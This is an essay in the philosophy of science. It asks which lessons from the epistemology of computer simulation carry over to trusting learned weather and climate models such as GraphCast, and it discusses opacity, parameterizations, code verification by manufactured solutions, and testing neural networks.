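# Which lessons from the epistemology of simulation transfer to trusting learned models

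## Simulations, learned models and the problem of trusting either

A computer simulation is a program that steps a mathematical model of a system forward in time. Simulation began in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, and scientists now use it in most fields, often for questions they cannot settle by experiment. A large simulation performs far more arithmetic than anyone could check, so philosophers of science asked what entitles scientists to believe the results. Their answers form the epistemology of simulation.

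A learned model, usually a neural network, is produced by a training algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs come close to recorded examples. Like simulations, learned models are too big to check by hand, and in some fields they now predict as well as the best simulations or better. It is less clear whether the reasons for trusting simulations apply to them, because many of those reasons seem to involve the scientific theory behind the simulation. Weather forecasting is a good test case because both kinds of model forecast the same storms, and within days everyone can see which forecast was closer.

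### One forecast made two ways

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a simulation, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and a learned model, AIFS. AIFS became fully operational on 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). New versions of both models went live on 12 May 2026, when ECMWF (2026) reported that the learned model was substantially better than the simulation at forecasting ocean waves several days ahead, and that its predicted snow cover was closer to observations.

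The simulation begins as a handful of equations for wind, temperature, moisture and the conservation of mass, which ECMWF publishes in full. The equation for temperature in ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), slightly condensed, is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} + A(T) - \frac{\kappa T_v\,\omega}{(1+(\delta-1)q)\,p} = P_T + K_T$$

The first term is the rate at which the temperature $T$ changes at a given place. $A(T)$ is the effect of wind carrying warmer or colder air there. The fraction describes how air warms under compression as it sinks and cools as it rises. In it, $\omega$ is vertical motion expressed as a change in pressure, $p$ is pressure, $q$ is humidity and $T_v$ is temperature corrected for moisture. The constants $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are ratios of physical quantities, such as the specific heat of dry air. On the right, $K_T$ is horizontal diffusion. $P_T$ contains the parameterizations,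 which are simplified formulas for processes too small or complex for the simulation to resolve, such as the growth of individual clouds.

No computer can apply this equation at every point of a continuous atmosphere, so the program discretizes the equation. It divides the air into layers, lays a grid of points over each layer, and uses the current values to calculate those a short time step ahead. It repeats this step until the end of the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that such a program only approximates the solution to the original equation, one hopes closely enough.

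GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, makes a ten-day forecast without any of these equations. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced it, describes a weather state as 227 variables at each of about a million grid points, or well over 200 million numbers. The network takes two such states, the present one and the one from six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. The program then feeds the prediction back in as input, and forty rounds of this produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

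GraphCast's forecasts depend on 36.7 million weights, numbers set in training that fix how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual training procedure: the algorithm starts from initial weights, uses a loss function to measure how far the network's predictions fall from the recorded answers, changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. Developers then test the network on examples kept out of training. GraphCast's developers trained it on weather from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on weather from 2018 onward. The record they used, ERA5, is a reanalysis, which ECMWF produces by combining past observations with a physics-based model. The model is used to "fill in the blanks" (Google DeepMind, 2023), so some physics reaches the network through its training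 data.

GraphCast is no longer a leading model. ECMWF ran it daily alongside three other outside models until May 2026, when *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) announced the end of that service and pointed to newer systems from national weather centers. GraphCast is still a fair example, because most of the learned models that such centers are now developing are also graph neural networks.

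"Parameter" means something different in a simulation than in a learned model. Some of the IFS's parameters are constants of nature or nearly so, like the radius of the Earth and the gas constant for dry air, which physicists can measure without a weather model. Others belong to the parameterizations and have a looser physical meaning. A third group belongs only to the numerical method. The time-stepping scheme, for instance, uses a reference temperature of 300 kelvin at every height and a reference surface pressure of 800 hectopascals. These values don't describe the real atmosphere, but the documentation gives the equation in which each one appears, so a meteorologist can see what it is for. No comparable documentation exists for the individual weights in GraphCast. There are 36.7 million of them, which together made the loss small, and no laboratory could measure one separately.

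GraphCast's developers released the model openly, so a user can print every weight, read the code that defines the network and look at the predicted winds and temperatures at each six-hour step. A user of the IFS can do the equivalent and can also see how much of a predicted warming came from sinking air and how much from the cloud formulas, because the program computes those contributions separately.

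### Too many steps, and steps without a meaning

Philosophers had a name for the difficulty of following such programs well before neural networks forecast the weather. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. He was writing about simulations, whose computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to examine and justify each one. He argued that this moved people away from the center of science in a way that earlier theoretical work had not.

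Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through* that the definition leaves unclear what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the full state of the atmosphere at each hour, there are few enough for a scientist to examine them all. If they are single additions, there are far too many to examine, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposed instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

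Beisbart considered a climate simulation that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 meters between 1990 and 2100, and asked what it would take to know why it gave that result. A scientist can explain the number within the model, by citing the starting conditions, the equations for ocean and atmosphere, and the fact that the program solves those equations closely enough. Trying to explain it by the computer's electrical states or its sequence of computations is hopeless. Beisbart added that a scientist who knows the explanation within the model may still not understand the result, since they may be unable to guess how the 0.44 meters would change if the model treated clouds differently.

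For a neural network most of that last explanation is missing. The starting state of a GraphCast forecast has a physical meaning and so does each six-hourly output. Between them there are only the computations, and the "dynamics" that a scientist would cite in place of the ocean and atmosphere equations are the weights themselves. Humphreys took up this problem in later work under the name representational opacity. As Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains the idea, most parts of an ordinary scientific model each stand for some part of the phenomenon. In a deep network the representation is distributed: many nodes share in representing one feature, and each node shares in representing many. It is also implicit, so that someone would have to infer what it refers to, often with no known method for doing so. Some of what the network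 represents may match no concept that humans have. (The contrast has exceptions. Scientific models contain noise terms and deliberate fictions, such as infinite populations, which stand for nothing real.)

The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of what is new about the opacity of learned models. A learned forecast takes a small fraction of the computation that a simulation needs, so by that measure GraphCast is less opaque than the IFS. Checking every multiplication in the IFS would show that the program had followed an algorithm that physicists designed to approximate known equations. The same check on GraphCast would show that the network had applied its weights correctly, but not why those weights forecast well. Studying how training produced the weights is of limited help. Stein and Raidl distinguish the opacity of the finished network from what they call learning opacity, the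 lack of understanding of how training arrived at it. They attribute learning opacity partly to the sensitivity of training to its initial weights and data, and suspect that some of it is irreducible.

How much a model's opacity matters depends on what the model is for. In Ratti's example of cancer genomics, biologists who want to explain a tumor mechanistically need to match parts of their model to genes and processes, which they can't do with a large network. If they want to sort tumors into types, they can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measures without examining how the network works inside. Ratti also objects that Humphreys focused too narrowly on the network, since people choose the problem, the data and the measure of success. Both points are fair, but the second mostly concerns who controls the research, and a well-chosen dataset does not give the weights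 a meaning. Other philosophers, including Juan Durán, accept the opacity and argue that people can gain knowledge from a reliable process without seeing inside it.

### What Winsberg said about simulations

The philosopher Eric Winsberg used the word "sanctioning" for the work that entitles scientists to rely on a simulation's results. Philosophy of science had mostly asked how evidence justifies theories. In *Sanctioning Models*, Winsberg (1999) argued that simulation needs an account of how scientists apply theories, because a long chain of inferences leads from accepted physics to a claim about a particular storm, and the claim is not automatically as well supported as the physics.

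Inferences from simulations are downward, meaning that they move from accepted theory, which provides part of their justification, to particular cases. They are motley, because the result also depends on approximations, parameterizations, hardware, coding tricks and laborious calibration. At every time step, for example, the IFS converts wind and temperature into a sum of waves and back, but it leaves humidity and rain on the grid, partly because the conversion can turn a positive quantity negative. That choice does not follow from any theory of the atmosphere. Finally, the inferences are autonomous, meaning that comparison with observation cannot fully justify them, because scientists usually simulate what they cannot observe well.

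The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two criticisms. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss objected that pencil-and-paper models also have all three features, and Winsberg replied that simulation is new in combining them. Wendy Parker objected that the list fits physics better than other fields. In the social sciences, researchers often simulate many individuals who follow simple rules, with no established theory behind the rules. In Thomas Schelling's well-known model of segregation, colored squares on a chessboard move according to a preference about their neighbors, and even mild preferences produce a divided board. Parker's objection seems right. Scientists were already using simulations without much theory before neural networks arrived, so a lack of theory cannot by itself make a learned model unusable.

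Learned weather models fit Winsberg's list unevenly. They are motley, since their forecasts depend on the network's design, the loss function and the training data, among many other things. They are hardly downward, since little in them is derived from theory. Weather is an unusual case for autonomy, because forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened, whichever kind of model produced it. Scientists can't check a climate projection for 2100 this way, so they have to rely much more on other grounds for trusting it.

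### Verification, validation and the other grounds of trust

Engineers and climate scientists usually divide the sanctioning of a simulation into verification and validation. Verification determines whether a program's output approximates the true solution of the model's equations. It includes code verification, which checks that the program correctly carries out the intended algorithm, and solution verification, which estimates how far the computed solution is from the true one. Validation determines whether the model represents its target well enough for the purpose at hand, mainly by comparing output with observations. Where data on the whole system are sparse, researchers can compare one subsystem at a time.

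Winsberg doubts that a simulation's equations and the method of solving them can be judged entirely separately. Modelers choose their equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes adjust them to cancel errors that the grid introduces. When such a program matches the observations, the match supports the combination of equations and method, but is little evidence for either alone. In that respect a working simulation is somewhat closer to a learned model than the textbook division suggests.

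Weather forecasters face the same problem in practice. Eleven institutions have contributed 42 sets of forecasts to a comparison of physical, learned and hybrid models supported by the World Meteorological Organization. In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) report that the learned models give highly accurate ten-day forecasts but smooth the weather in unphysical ways and predict only some of the quantities a weather service needs. Verification specialists are therefore designing tests for properties that forecasters generally take for granted in physical models, "perhaps unjustifiably", as the paper puts it.

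Scientists who defend a simulation's results can point to six things:

- theory, when the equations come from physics that has passed many other tests;
- verified code;
- an estimate of the numerical error;
- validation against observations;
- a track record of successful use;
- agreement with other models.

Some of these clearly presuppose equations. A network such as GraphCast has no governing equations, so there is no true solution against which to measure its numerical error. A track record may also depend on theory, although it seems that any forecaster could earn one without it. Past success supports tomorrow's forecast only if there is some reason to expect tomorrow to be like the past, and for a simulation part of the reason is that the laws of motion and heat will not have changed. So we need to ask whether each of the six depends on theory, perhaps in a way that is easy to overlook,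 or would hold for any model.

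## What theory contributed to trust in simulations, and how much of it learned models lack

Theory comes first on that list, and several of the other grounds depend on it. It has four uses in a simulation built from well-tested physics. It gives modelers a reason to expect the simulation to hold in untried conditions. It gives the parameters a meaning, so people can measure them independently. It determines what counts as an error, and it helps modelers find the fault when a run goes wrong. A learned model might lack one of these and keep another, so it helps to consider one number from each kind of model in relation to all four uses.

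### A viscosity and a weight

Viscosity is a fluid's resistance to flowing. For water and air, Newton's law of viscosity relates it to the drag between neighboring layers of the fluid:

$$\tau = \mu \frac{du}{dy}$$

Here $\tau$ is the force per unit area between the layers, $du/dy$ is how quickly the speed changes from one layer to the next, and $\mu$ is the viscosity. An engineer who simulates water flowing around a new ship's hull needs a value for $\mu$, which a technician can measure without a ship by timing water as it runs through a narrow tube. At 20 °C, the value is about 0.001 pascal-seconds.

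The value of $\mu$ measured in the tube should also work for the hull, because under the law $\mu$ depends on the fluid and its temperature, not on the shape of whatever the fluid flows past. The law is also known to fail for blood and wet paint, whose viscosity depends on how fast they flow, so the engineer knows in advance some cases where the simulation would go wrong.

Nobody could measure one of GraphCast's weights separately in a laboratory, and even the forecasts don't determine it. If a programmer swapped two nodes in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, the weights would change places and every forecast would stay the same. The only reason to expect any one weight to work next winter is that it worked, together with all the others, on past winters.

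If the engineer types 0.01 instead of 0.001, that is a mistake even if it happens to bring the simulated drag closer to the drag on a real hull. A learned model's weight can be mistaken only in a limited sense. A damaged file might contain a different number from the one training produced, but the number training produced can be wrong only in that it leaves the loss higher than it could be.

If the simulated drag is too high, the engineer can separately check possible causes such as the viscosity, the treatment of turbulence and the grid near the hull. GraphCast's developers could change a weight and see how the forecasts changed, but they would have little reason to pick one weight over another. In practice, developers change the data, the loss function or the network's design and train again.

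### Tuning and useful falsehoods

The viscosity of air hardly matters at the scale of a weather model's grid, though, and the parameters that do matter are much harder to measure. Many of them are in the parameterizations of clouds. Erfani (2026), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, places parameterizations at the intersection of physics and empiricism. In a parameterization, the program passes its large-scale wind, temperature and moisture to formulas with empirical constants, then feeds the results back into the main equations.

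Each such formula needs a closure assumption, a supposed physical relationship between the large-scale conditions that the model resolves and the small-scale process that it doesn't. One common assumption was that cumulus convection, the rising of warm air that builds heaped clouds, occurs only where the surrounding air is unstable in a particular way. Kawamleh (2021) points out in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* that observers could test this. Thompson and colleagues found in 1979 that instability was lower where there was more convection, which reduced confidence in models that used the assumption. People can therefore check a closure assumption, as they can viscosity, without running the model.

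Often, neither first principles nor observations determine the constants' values, so modelers tune them. Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025) describe tuning the ICON-A climate model as adjusting uncertain parameters until the model best matches a set of observations, such as the global radiation balance or global cloud cover. Training a learned model could fairly be described the same way. Climate modelers tune far fewer numbers and know which formula each one belongs to. But the tuned values are not measurements, and a good match to the observations used for tuning is weak evidence that the model will be right about a different climate.

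Some numerical devices don't describe the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from early climate modeling that the philosopher Johannes Lenhard used. In 1956 Norman Phillips produced a simulated atmosphere that looked realistic for about four weeks and then broke down because errors from the grid compounded. In 1966 Akio Arakawa published a remedy, a new way to calculate how the wind carries vorticity, the local spin of the air. This term can be written in three ways that are equivalent in the exact mathematics but give different answers on a grid. Arakawa found that the average of the three keeps the total kinetic energy and the total squared vorticity constant, which stops the errors from growing without limit. Lenhard emphasized that the real atmosphere does not conserve kinetic energy, because friction turns some of it into heat. He argued that Arakawa's method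 succeeded because it kept the simulation stable, not because it described the atmosphere more accurately.

This seems slightly unfair to Arakawa, because the equations without friction do conserve both quantities, and a modeler can add friction in a separate term. The operator therefore restores a property that the theory had and the grid had destroyed. Artificial viscosity is a clearer case. A real shock wave is much thinner than a grid cell, and a program that uses the fluid's real viscosity tends to produce wild oscillations around the shock. Programmers therefore add a much larger viscosity, which spreads the shock over a few cells. This viscosity is wrong for the actual fluid, but engineers rely on the results anyway.

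### Whether a training recipe can earn credentials

Winsberg argued that such devices, like other techniques for building models, can come to deserve trust over a long period of use, much as laboratory instruments do in the philosopher Ian Hacking's account of experiment. Engineers have used artificial viscosity on many problems, including some with exact solutions, and they know roughly how much it blurs a shock. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against calling such techniques "self-vindicated" if that suggests that use alone makes them trustworthy. This seems right, because a history of use supports trust only if it includes tests that the technique could have failed.

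If a false viscosity can earn trust, a network design or a training recipe probably can too, and some evidence suggests that the recipe would earn most of it. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reviews three learned models, AIFS, GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which all make good forecasts several days ahead with quite different architectures. According to the design studies it cites, no single family of architectures accounts for the skill, once the networks are flexible enough and the training is well tuned.

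Modelers also partly understand how training on squared error fails. If several outcomes $x$ are possible, the single prediction $c$ that minimizes the expected squared error $E[(x-c)^2]$ is their average. If a sharp front might arrive in either of two places, a forecast that picks the wrong one is penalized both where the front is missing and where it wrongly appears, so training favors a blur across both places. Like the blurring of a shock by artificial viscosity, this is a side effect that modelers can expect and whose cause they understand.

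The comparison is limited because engineers have tried artificial viscosity on explosions, aircraft and stars, while developers have mostly tried the weather recipes on one planet and one dataset, ERA5. It is also doubtful that a recipe's track record justifies trusting each network trained with it. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado raised a similar doubt about simulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with human mathematicians. We don't trust someone to do mathematics well just because we trust the rules of mathematics; we want evidence that the person is good at it. An engineer who adds artificial viscosity to a new program can at least read the equation that contains it, but two training runs with the same recipe can produce different weights, so someone has to test both networks.

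### Physics inside learned models

Learned weather models contain more theory than their lack of governing equations suggests. Some of it comes from reanalysis, the data on which most of them train. Beucler and colleagues add that the starting state for each forecast usually comes from a physics-based model, and that learned models which forecast weeks ahead often take physical forecasts as inputs. Some developers are trying to train networks directly on observations. Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, warn that such networks must cope with sparse coverage and changes to the instruments, and Beucler and colleagues note that even the observational products incorporate physical modeling.

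Erfani finds that the design of learned weather models also draws on theory. Most of them step the atmosphere forward from one state to the next because physicists have posed the problem that way since Vilhelm Bjerknes in 1904. Someone who saw the same data without labels might well choose a method closer to video prediction. Physical models have equations for how temperature, moisture and horizontal wind change over time. They have no such equations for vertical motion or the height of a given pressure level, which they calculate from the other variables at each step. Learned models usually step all these variables forward together, so nothing guarantees that their heights will be consistent with their temperatures.

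Learning physics from training data provides only a little of what theory provides in a simulation. The examples roughly obey the equations, so a network that imitates the examples closely will usually produce plausible weather. But the network doesn't contain the equations, and learning from examples doesn't give it their generality. It also picks up errors in the data. Beucler and colleagues compared forecasts of 2023's Typhoon Saola with a separate archive of storm observations. The learned models' tracks were broadly realistic for the first few days, but their intensity forecasts were poor, which is consistent with known biases in the ERA5 reanalysis. Networks trained on reanalysis can also have a weak or missing butterfly effect, so small changes to the starting state don't grow as they would in the real atmosphere.

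Building physics into a learned model can provide assurance about untried conditions that training can't. For example, a network can predict every term of an energy budget except one, and the program can calculate the last term so that the budget balances. The budget will then balance in any climate, whatever the network's weights are. This assurance is narrow, because a forecast can conserve energy and still predict rain in the wrong country.

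NeuralGCM, a model from Google, keeps a conventional solver for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and puts a neural network inside it in place of the parameterizations. Shipway and colleagues call this kind of model hybrid-integrated, because the two parts influence each other as the forecast runs. Theory has the same uses in the solver as in an ordinary simulation. The network's weights are as obscure as GraphCast's, but its outputs are physical quantities, rates of heating or moistening, so a physicist can ask whether they are reasonable.

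Training takes account of errors in the whole system, so the network may learn to correct for the coarseness of the grid as well as to stand in for clouds. Its heating rates would then no longer represent the effects of clouds alone. The same problem arises when modelers choose equations to cancel errors from the grid.

### Learning from a simulation that is itself opaque

Meteorologists understand the physics behind reanalysis fairly well and have plenty of observations to compare it with. Astronomers who image black holes are in a harder position. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, and each pair supplies a sample of the signal. The samples are so sparse and noisy that many very different images would fit them, so imaging algorithms need extra assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be.

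Astronomers are interested in learned methods mainly because they collect data faster than they can analyze it. The only image of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy, comes from observations made in 2017. But a learned method needs examples to train on. Nobody has close-up pictures of black holes, so the examples can come from simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that any new problems learned methods cause come from the simulations used to train them, not from the opacity of the networks. These simulations have governing equations, from general relativity and the physics of magnetized fluids. But they still consider the simulations of Sagittarius A* opaque, meaning that modelers don't fully understand which features account for the simulations' successes and failures. So modelers may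 be unable to locate a fault even with a full set of equations. A network trained on the simulations could learn the fault along with the physics, and there is no archive of close observations, as there is for typhoons, that would expose it.

Doboszewski and Elder would accept a learned method among the other imaging algorithms wherever different methods provide independent checks on its results, and they don't think astronomers should avoid opaque networks or need to make them transparent. This is reasonable, but it makes the origin of the training data important. A method that depends on the same plasma simulations as the training data does not provide the independent check they require.

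### Kawamleh's argument about clouds

Kawamleh drew a more pessimistic conclusion from climate models in which a network replaces the parameterization of clouds. The network usually learns from a cloud-resolving model, a simulation fine enough to represent large convective clouds directly but too computationally demanding to run over the whole globe for long. Modelers hope to get the accuracy of the fine model with a small fraction of the computation.

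Her main case is Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine's *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018). They trained a nine-layer network on about a year of output, or 140 million samples, from a climate model with a small cloud-resolving model inside each grid column. They then put the network into a climate model and ran the combined model for up to 50 simulated years. It reproduced the original's average climate and much of its variability, and effectively conserved energy. It also ran stably when they changed sea surface temperatures by up to 3 kelvin. With a change of 4 kelvin, the tropical rain belt blurred, unrealistic patterns developed in the lower atmosphere, and the temperature errors became large, particularly in the stratosphere.

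Rasp and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network had learned the details of its training data too closely. Kawamleh argues that the deeper cause is that the network does not represent convection, even indirectly. Modelers can improve a conventional parameterization by representing the process better, and they can test its assumptions against observations, as Thompson and colleagues did. With a network, she says, they can only check how well the output fits. They can learn little from that fit, because modelers had already tuned parts of the cloud-resolving model to observations before the network was fitted to its output.

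She considers an objection to this last step. Modelers tend to tune quantities such as cloud microphysics but judge the network on others, such as average temperature, so the judgment might still be independent of the tuning. She answers that training removes this independence. Rasp and colleagues trained the network on temperature profiles from the original model and then judged it partly on how well it reproduced them.

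Kawamleh's evidence doesn't establish that learned models fail to generalize because they don't represent processes. Of the four failures she lists, one concerned Lorenz systems, which are small sets of equations for studying chaos, and two involved random forests, which predict by averaging training examples and so cannot extrapolate. The network's failure at 4 kelvin of warming does show that its range was limited, but Kawamleh herself warns that a conventional parameterization tuned to today's climate might also fail in a much warmer one.

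The choice of inputs matters too. The amount of water vapor in the air rises steeply with warming, but relative humidity stays roughly between 0 and 100 percent in any climate, so a network that receives relative humidity will receive fewer values outside its training range. Theory still helps here by guiding the modeler's choice of inputs, even though the network contains no representation of convection.

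Some researchers think learning works better than theory for clouds. Janni Yuval, who works on learned cloud models, told Communications of the ACM that learning directly from high-resolution data would be "much more accurate" than a simplified theory. Networks may also find relationships that physicists can use. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (2024) reports that a ten-parameter equation can capture what neural networks learned about cloud cover and rival their accuracy. A physicist can read such an equation and ask whether it should hold in warmer air, a kind of evaluation that Kawamleh thought networks ruled out. But the equation's ten parameters still come from fitting, and nobody can measure them as a technician measures viscosity.

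Later learned parameterizations are more stable, and *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) describes one. But stability is a weaker requirement than the one Kawamleh set, because a climate model can run for decades without crashing and still simulate the wrong amount of warming.

Many climate modelers seem to think she is at least partly right. *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning* argues that physical parameterizations are key to reliable projections, and proposes using machine learning to calibrate them. A dissertation by Heuer (2026) draws on joint work that aims to go beyond the training data by mixing learned and conventional parameterizations according to confidence.

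Beucler and colleagues, who develop learned climate models, propose two minimum requirements for them. Developers should stress-test the models outside the range of their training data, and the models should represent influences such as greenhouse gases explicitly enough for scientists to vary each one separately. Meeting these requirements takes inputs that represent identifiable influences on the climate, but it doesn't take interpretable weights.

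## Code verification and its substitutes when there are no governing equations

A simulation built on sound physics can still give wrong answers because of a programming mistake. The program may run smoothly and produce plausible results, and the scientist usually can't check them against the right answer, because a known answer would make the simulation unnecessary. Engineers have a good method for finding such mistakes, but it works only if the simulation has equations.

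### Manufactured solutions

The obvious way to test a program is to give it a problem with a known exact solution. Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, notes that complicated equations have few exact solutions, and that these often leave some terms untested. For example, when a fluid flows between two parallel plates, one of them moving, its speed changes linearly across the gap. The diffusion term depends on the second derivative of speed, so it is zero everywhere, and a program that doubled it by mistake would still pass.

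The method of manufactured solutions works backward. The tester chooses the solution first, then changes the problem so that the solution is exact. For example, the equation for heat spreading along a rod is

$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} - \alpha\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2} = 0$$

where $T$ is temperature and $\alpha$ measures how readily heat spreads. The tester might choose $T = e^t \sin x$. This does not solve the equation, because substituting it into the left side gives $(1+\alpha)e^t\sin x$ instead of zero. The tester therefore adds that expression to the right side as a source term, an artificial supply of heat:

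$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} - \alpha\frac{\partial^2 T}{\partial x^2} = (1+\alpha)e^t\sin x$$

With the source term added, $e^t \sin x$ is an exact solution. No real rod heats up this way, but the test only checks whether the program solves the equation it is given. The tester puts the source term into the program, takes the temperatures at the start and at the ends of the rod from the chosen solution, and runs the program on finer and finer grids.

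Once the grid is fine enough, the error $E$ is roughly $Ch^p$, where $h$ is the grid spacing, $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. Programmers can derive the theoretical $p$ from the formulas in the program before they run it. The usual formula for a second derivative has order 2, so halving the spacing should divide the error by four. The errors on two grids give the observed order:

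$$p = \frac{\ln(E_{\text{coarse}}/E_{\text{fine}})}{\ln r}$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the two spacings. A correct program and one with a bug might give these errors:

| Grid spacing | Error, correct program | Error, program with a bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 1/4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The correct program has an observed order of $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$, as designed. The other has $\ln 2/\ln 2 = 1$, perhaps because it uses a cruder formula at the ends of the rod. If the programmer had entered the wrong value of $\alpha$, the results would approach a different function and the error would stop shrinking.

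The correct program also has an error of 0.16 on the middle grid, so an error of that size is not suspicious by itself. The tester can recognize the bug only by calculating from the mathematics how fast the error should fall.

Roy's worked example tests two supersonic-flow programs on five grids, from 9 by 9 to 129 by 129 points, and both programs show roughly second-order accuracy. Engineers still use the method routinely. For example, *A global mass-preserving numerical method for low-Mach-number real-gas flows in closed systems* (2026) reports second-order accuracy for a new gas-flow program on grids from 16 to 256 cells per side.

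A code can fail verification because the manufactured solution was poorly chosen. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, tested a conventional flow solver with one manufactured solution and found that the errors grew as the grid became finer, giving an observed order of −0.06. That solution conflicted with the way the solver treats the edge of the flow. A solution that vanished more smoothly at the edge gave an order of 1.99.

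According to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a Sandia National Laboratories report, the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. But *Rigorous Code Verification* (Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan, 2019) notes that the order test misses bugs whose errors shrink at the same rate as the numerical method's own error. The work can also be slow. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) describes its use on a toolkit for simulating plasmas, and the blog post *Is my code correct?* (2016) describes nearly a year of frustrating work that uncovered some subtle bugs but no critical ones.

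### The missing specification

GraphCast's developers can verify much of their code, because the training algorithm and the program that applies the weights both have definitions to check them against. Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that neural networks consist entirely of mathematics and code, so in principle they are fully specified. But this specification covers how to compute a forecast from the weights and how to adjust the weights during training, not what the forecast should be.

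Aviation engineers face the same gap, because they normally trace each part of an aircraft's software to a requirement. SAE International (2025), in a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft, describes the low-level design that training produces as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

GraphCast has no governing equation into which a tester could substitute a manufactured solution, so there is no source term to derive. The tester could train a new network on a known function, but this would test the training code, not GraphCast's weights. There is also no theoretical order of convergence to compare with the observed one. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, give three reasons for this. Most neural networks have no known rate of convergence, nobody has a general procedure for enlarging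 a network as the data increase, and training can get stuck, so that the error stops falling even when the code is correct. Convergence tests are feasible, they write, for some learned models with better theory, such as Gaussian processes.

Bugs are also harder to notice in a learned model because training can compensate for them. If a programmer accidentally doubles the output of one layer, training can halve the weights in the next, and the forecasts may be as good as before. If the program instead shifts the humidity data by one grid point, the network can learn to partly correct for the shift, and its score may drop only slightly. The developers may not suspect a bug, because they don't know what score a correct program would have earned. Nguyen notes that different implementations of the same learning algorithm often perform quite differently, which makes a small shortfall even weaker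 evidence of a bug.

The training data pair each input with a recorded answer, but they don't work as a specification because they cover only past weather and contain errors that developers don't want a network to reproduce, such as ERA5's poor typhoon intensities. The real weather is a reasonable standard for a forecast, but checking a network against it is validation rather than code verification, and a simulation needs validation as well.

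### Testing the training code

The tests that remain possible are narrower, and the gradient check is the closest to a manufactured solution. Training relies on gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with each weight. The program calculates them with the rules of calculus, and a tester can compare the result with a direct estimate, made by moving one weight slightly up and down. If the loss were $w^3$, its gradient at $w = 2$ would be exactly 12. Moving $w$ by 0.01 each way gives an estimate of 12.0001, and halving the movement should divide the discrepancy by four. The order-of-accuracy test still works here because calculus gives both the exact gradient and the rate at which the estimate should approach it.

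A successful gradient check shows that the program differentiates its loss function correctly, but the loss function itself may still be wrong. Grid points crowd together near the poles, so a weather model's loss should usually weight each point by the area it represents. If the programmer left out the weights, the check would still pass, because the gradients would be correct for the unweighted loss.

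Synthetic problems test more of the training code at once. Jakeman and colleagues suggest generating artificial data from a randomly chosen model, training on those data, and comparing the recovered parameters or predictions with the true ones. For a neural network, it is better to compare predictions, since different weights can give the same function. They also recommend repeating the training with different data samples and random starting points to show how much of the error comes from chance. Good results show that the code can learn a function of a kind the network can represent, but the atmosphere may not follow such a function. Poor results could be due to a bug or to a training run that got stuck.

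Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right output for any input. The tester needs only a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs, and if the relation fails, the program has a bug. For instance, a program that calculates sines should give the same answer for $x$ and $\pi - x$. GraphCast is a graph neural network, so its forecast for each place should stay the same, apart from rounding, if the program lists the grid points in a different order but keeps the connections between them. A forecast also should not depend on which other forecasts the computer processes in the same batch.

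Symmetries of the atmosphere are less reliable for this purpose. If the whole planet were turned 90 degrees, continents and sunlight included, the weather should turn with it. A network that takes longitude as an input and has seen only one arrangement of continents might fail this test even if its code were correct. Passing metamorphic tests is also weak evidence of skill, because a program that forecast 10 °C everywhere, every day, would pass all the weather tests just described.

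### Proofs about networks

All these tests cover a limited number of inputs, whereas formal verification aims to prove that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given region. The most widely studied property is local robustness, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). An image classifier is locally robust around a picture if it gives the same label to that picture and to every other picture within a set distance of it.

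The usual approach calculates bounds on each layer's output from bounds on its input. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output is $z = y_1 + y_2$. Since $z$ equals $2x_1$, it must lie between −2 and 2. But simple interval arithmetic gives bounds of −4 and 4, because it adds the separate bounds on $y_1$ and $y_2$, each −2 to 2, without accounting for the connection between them.

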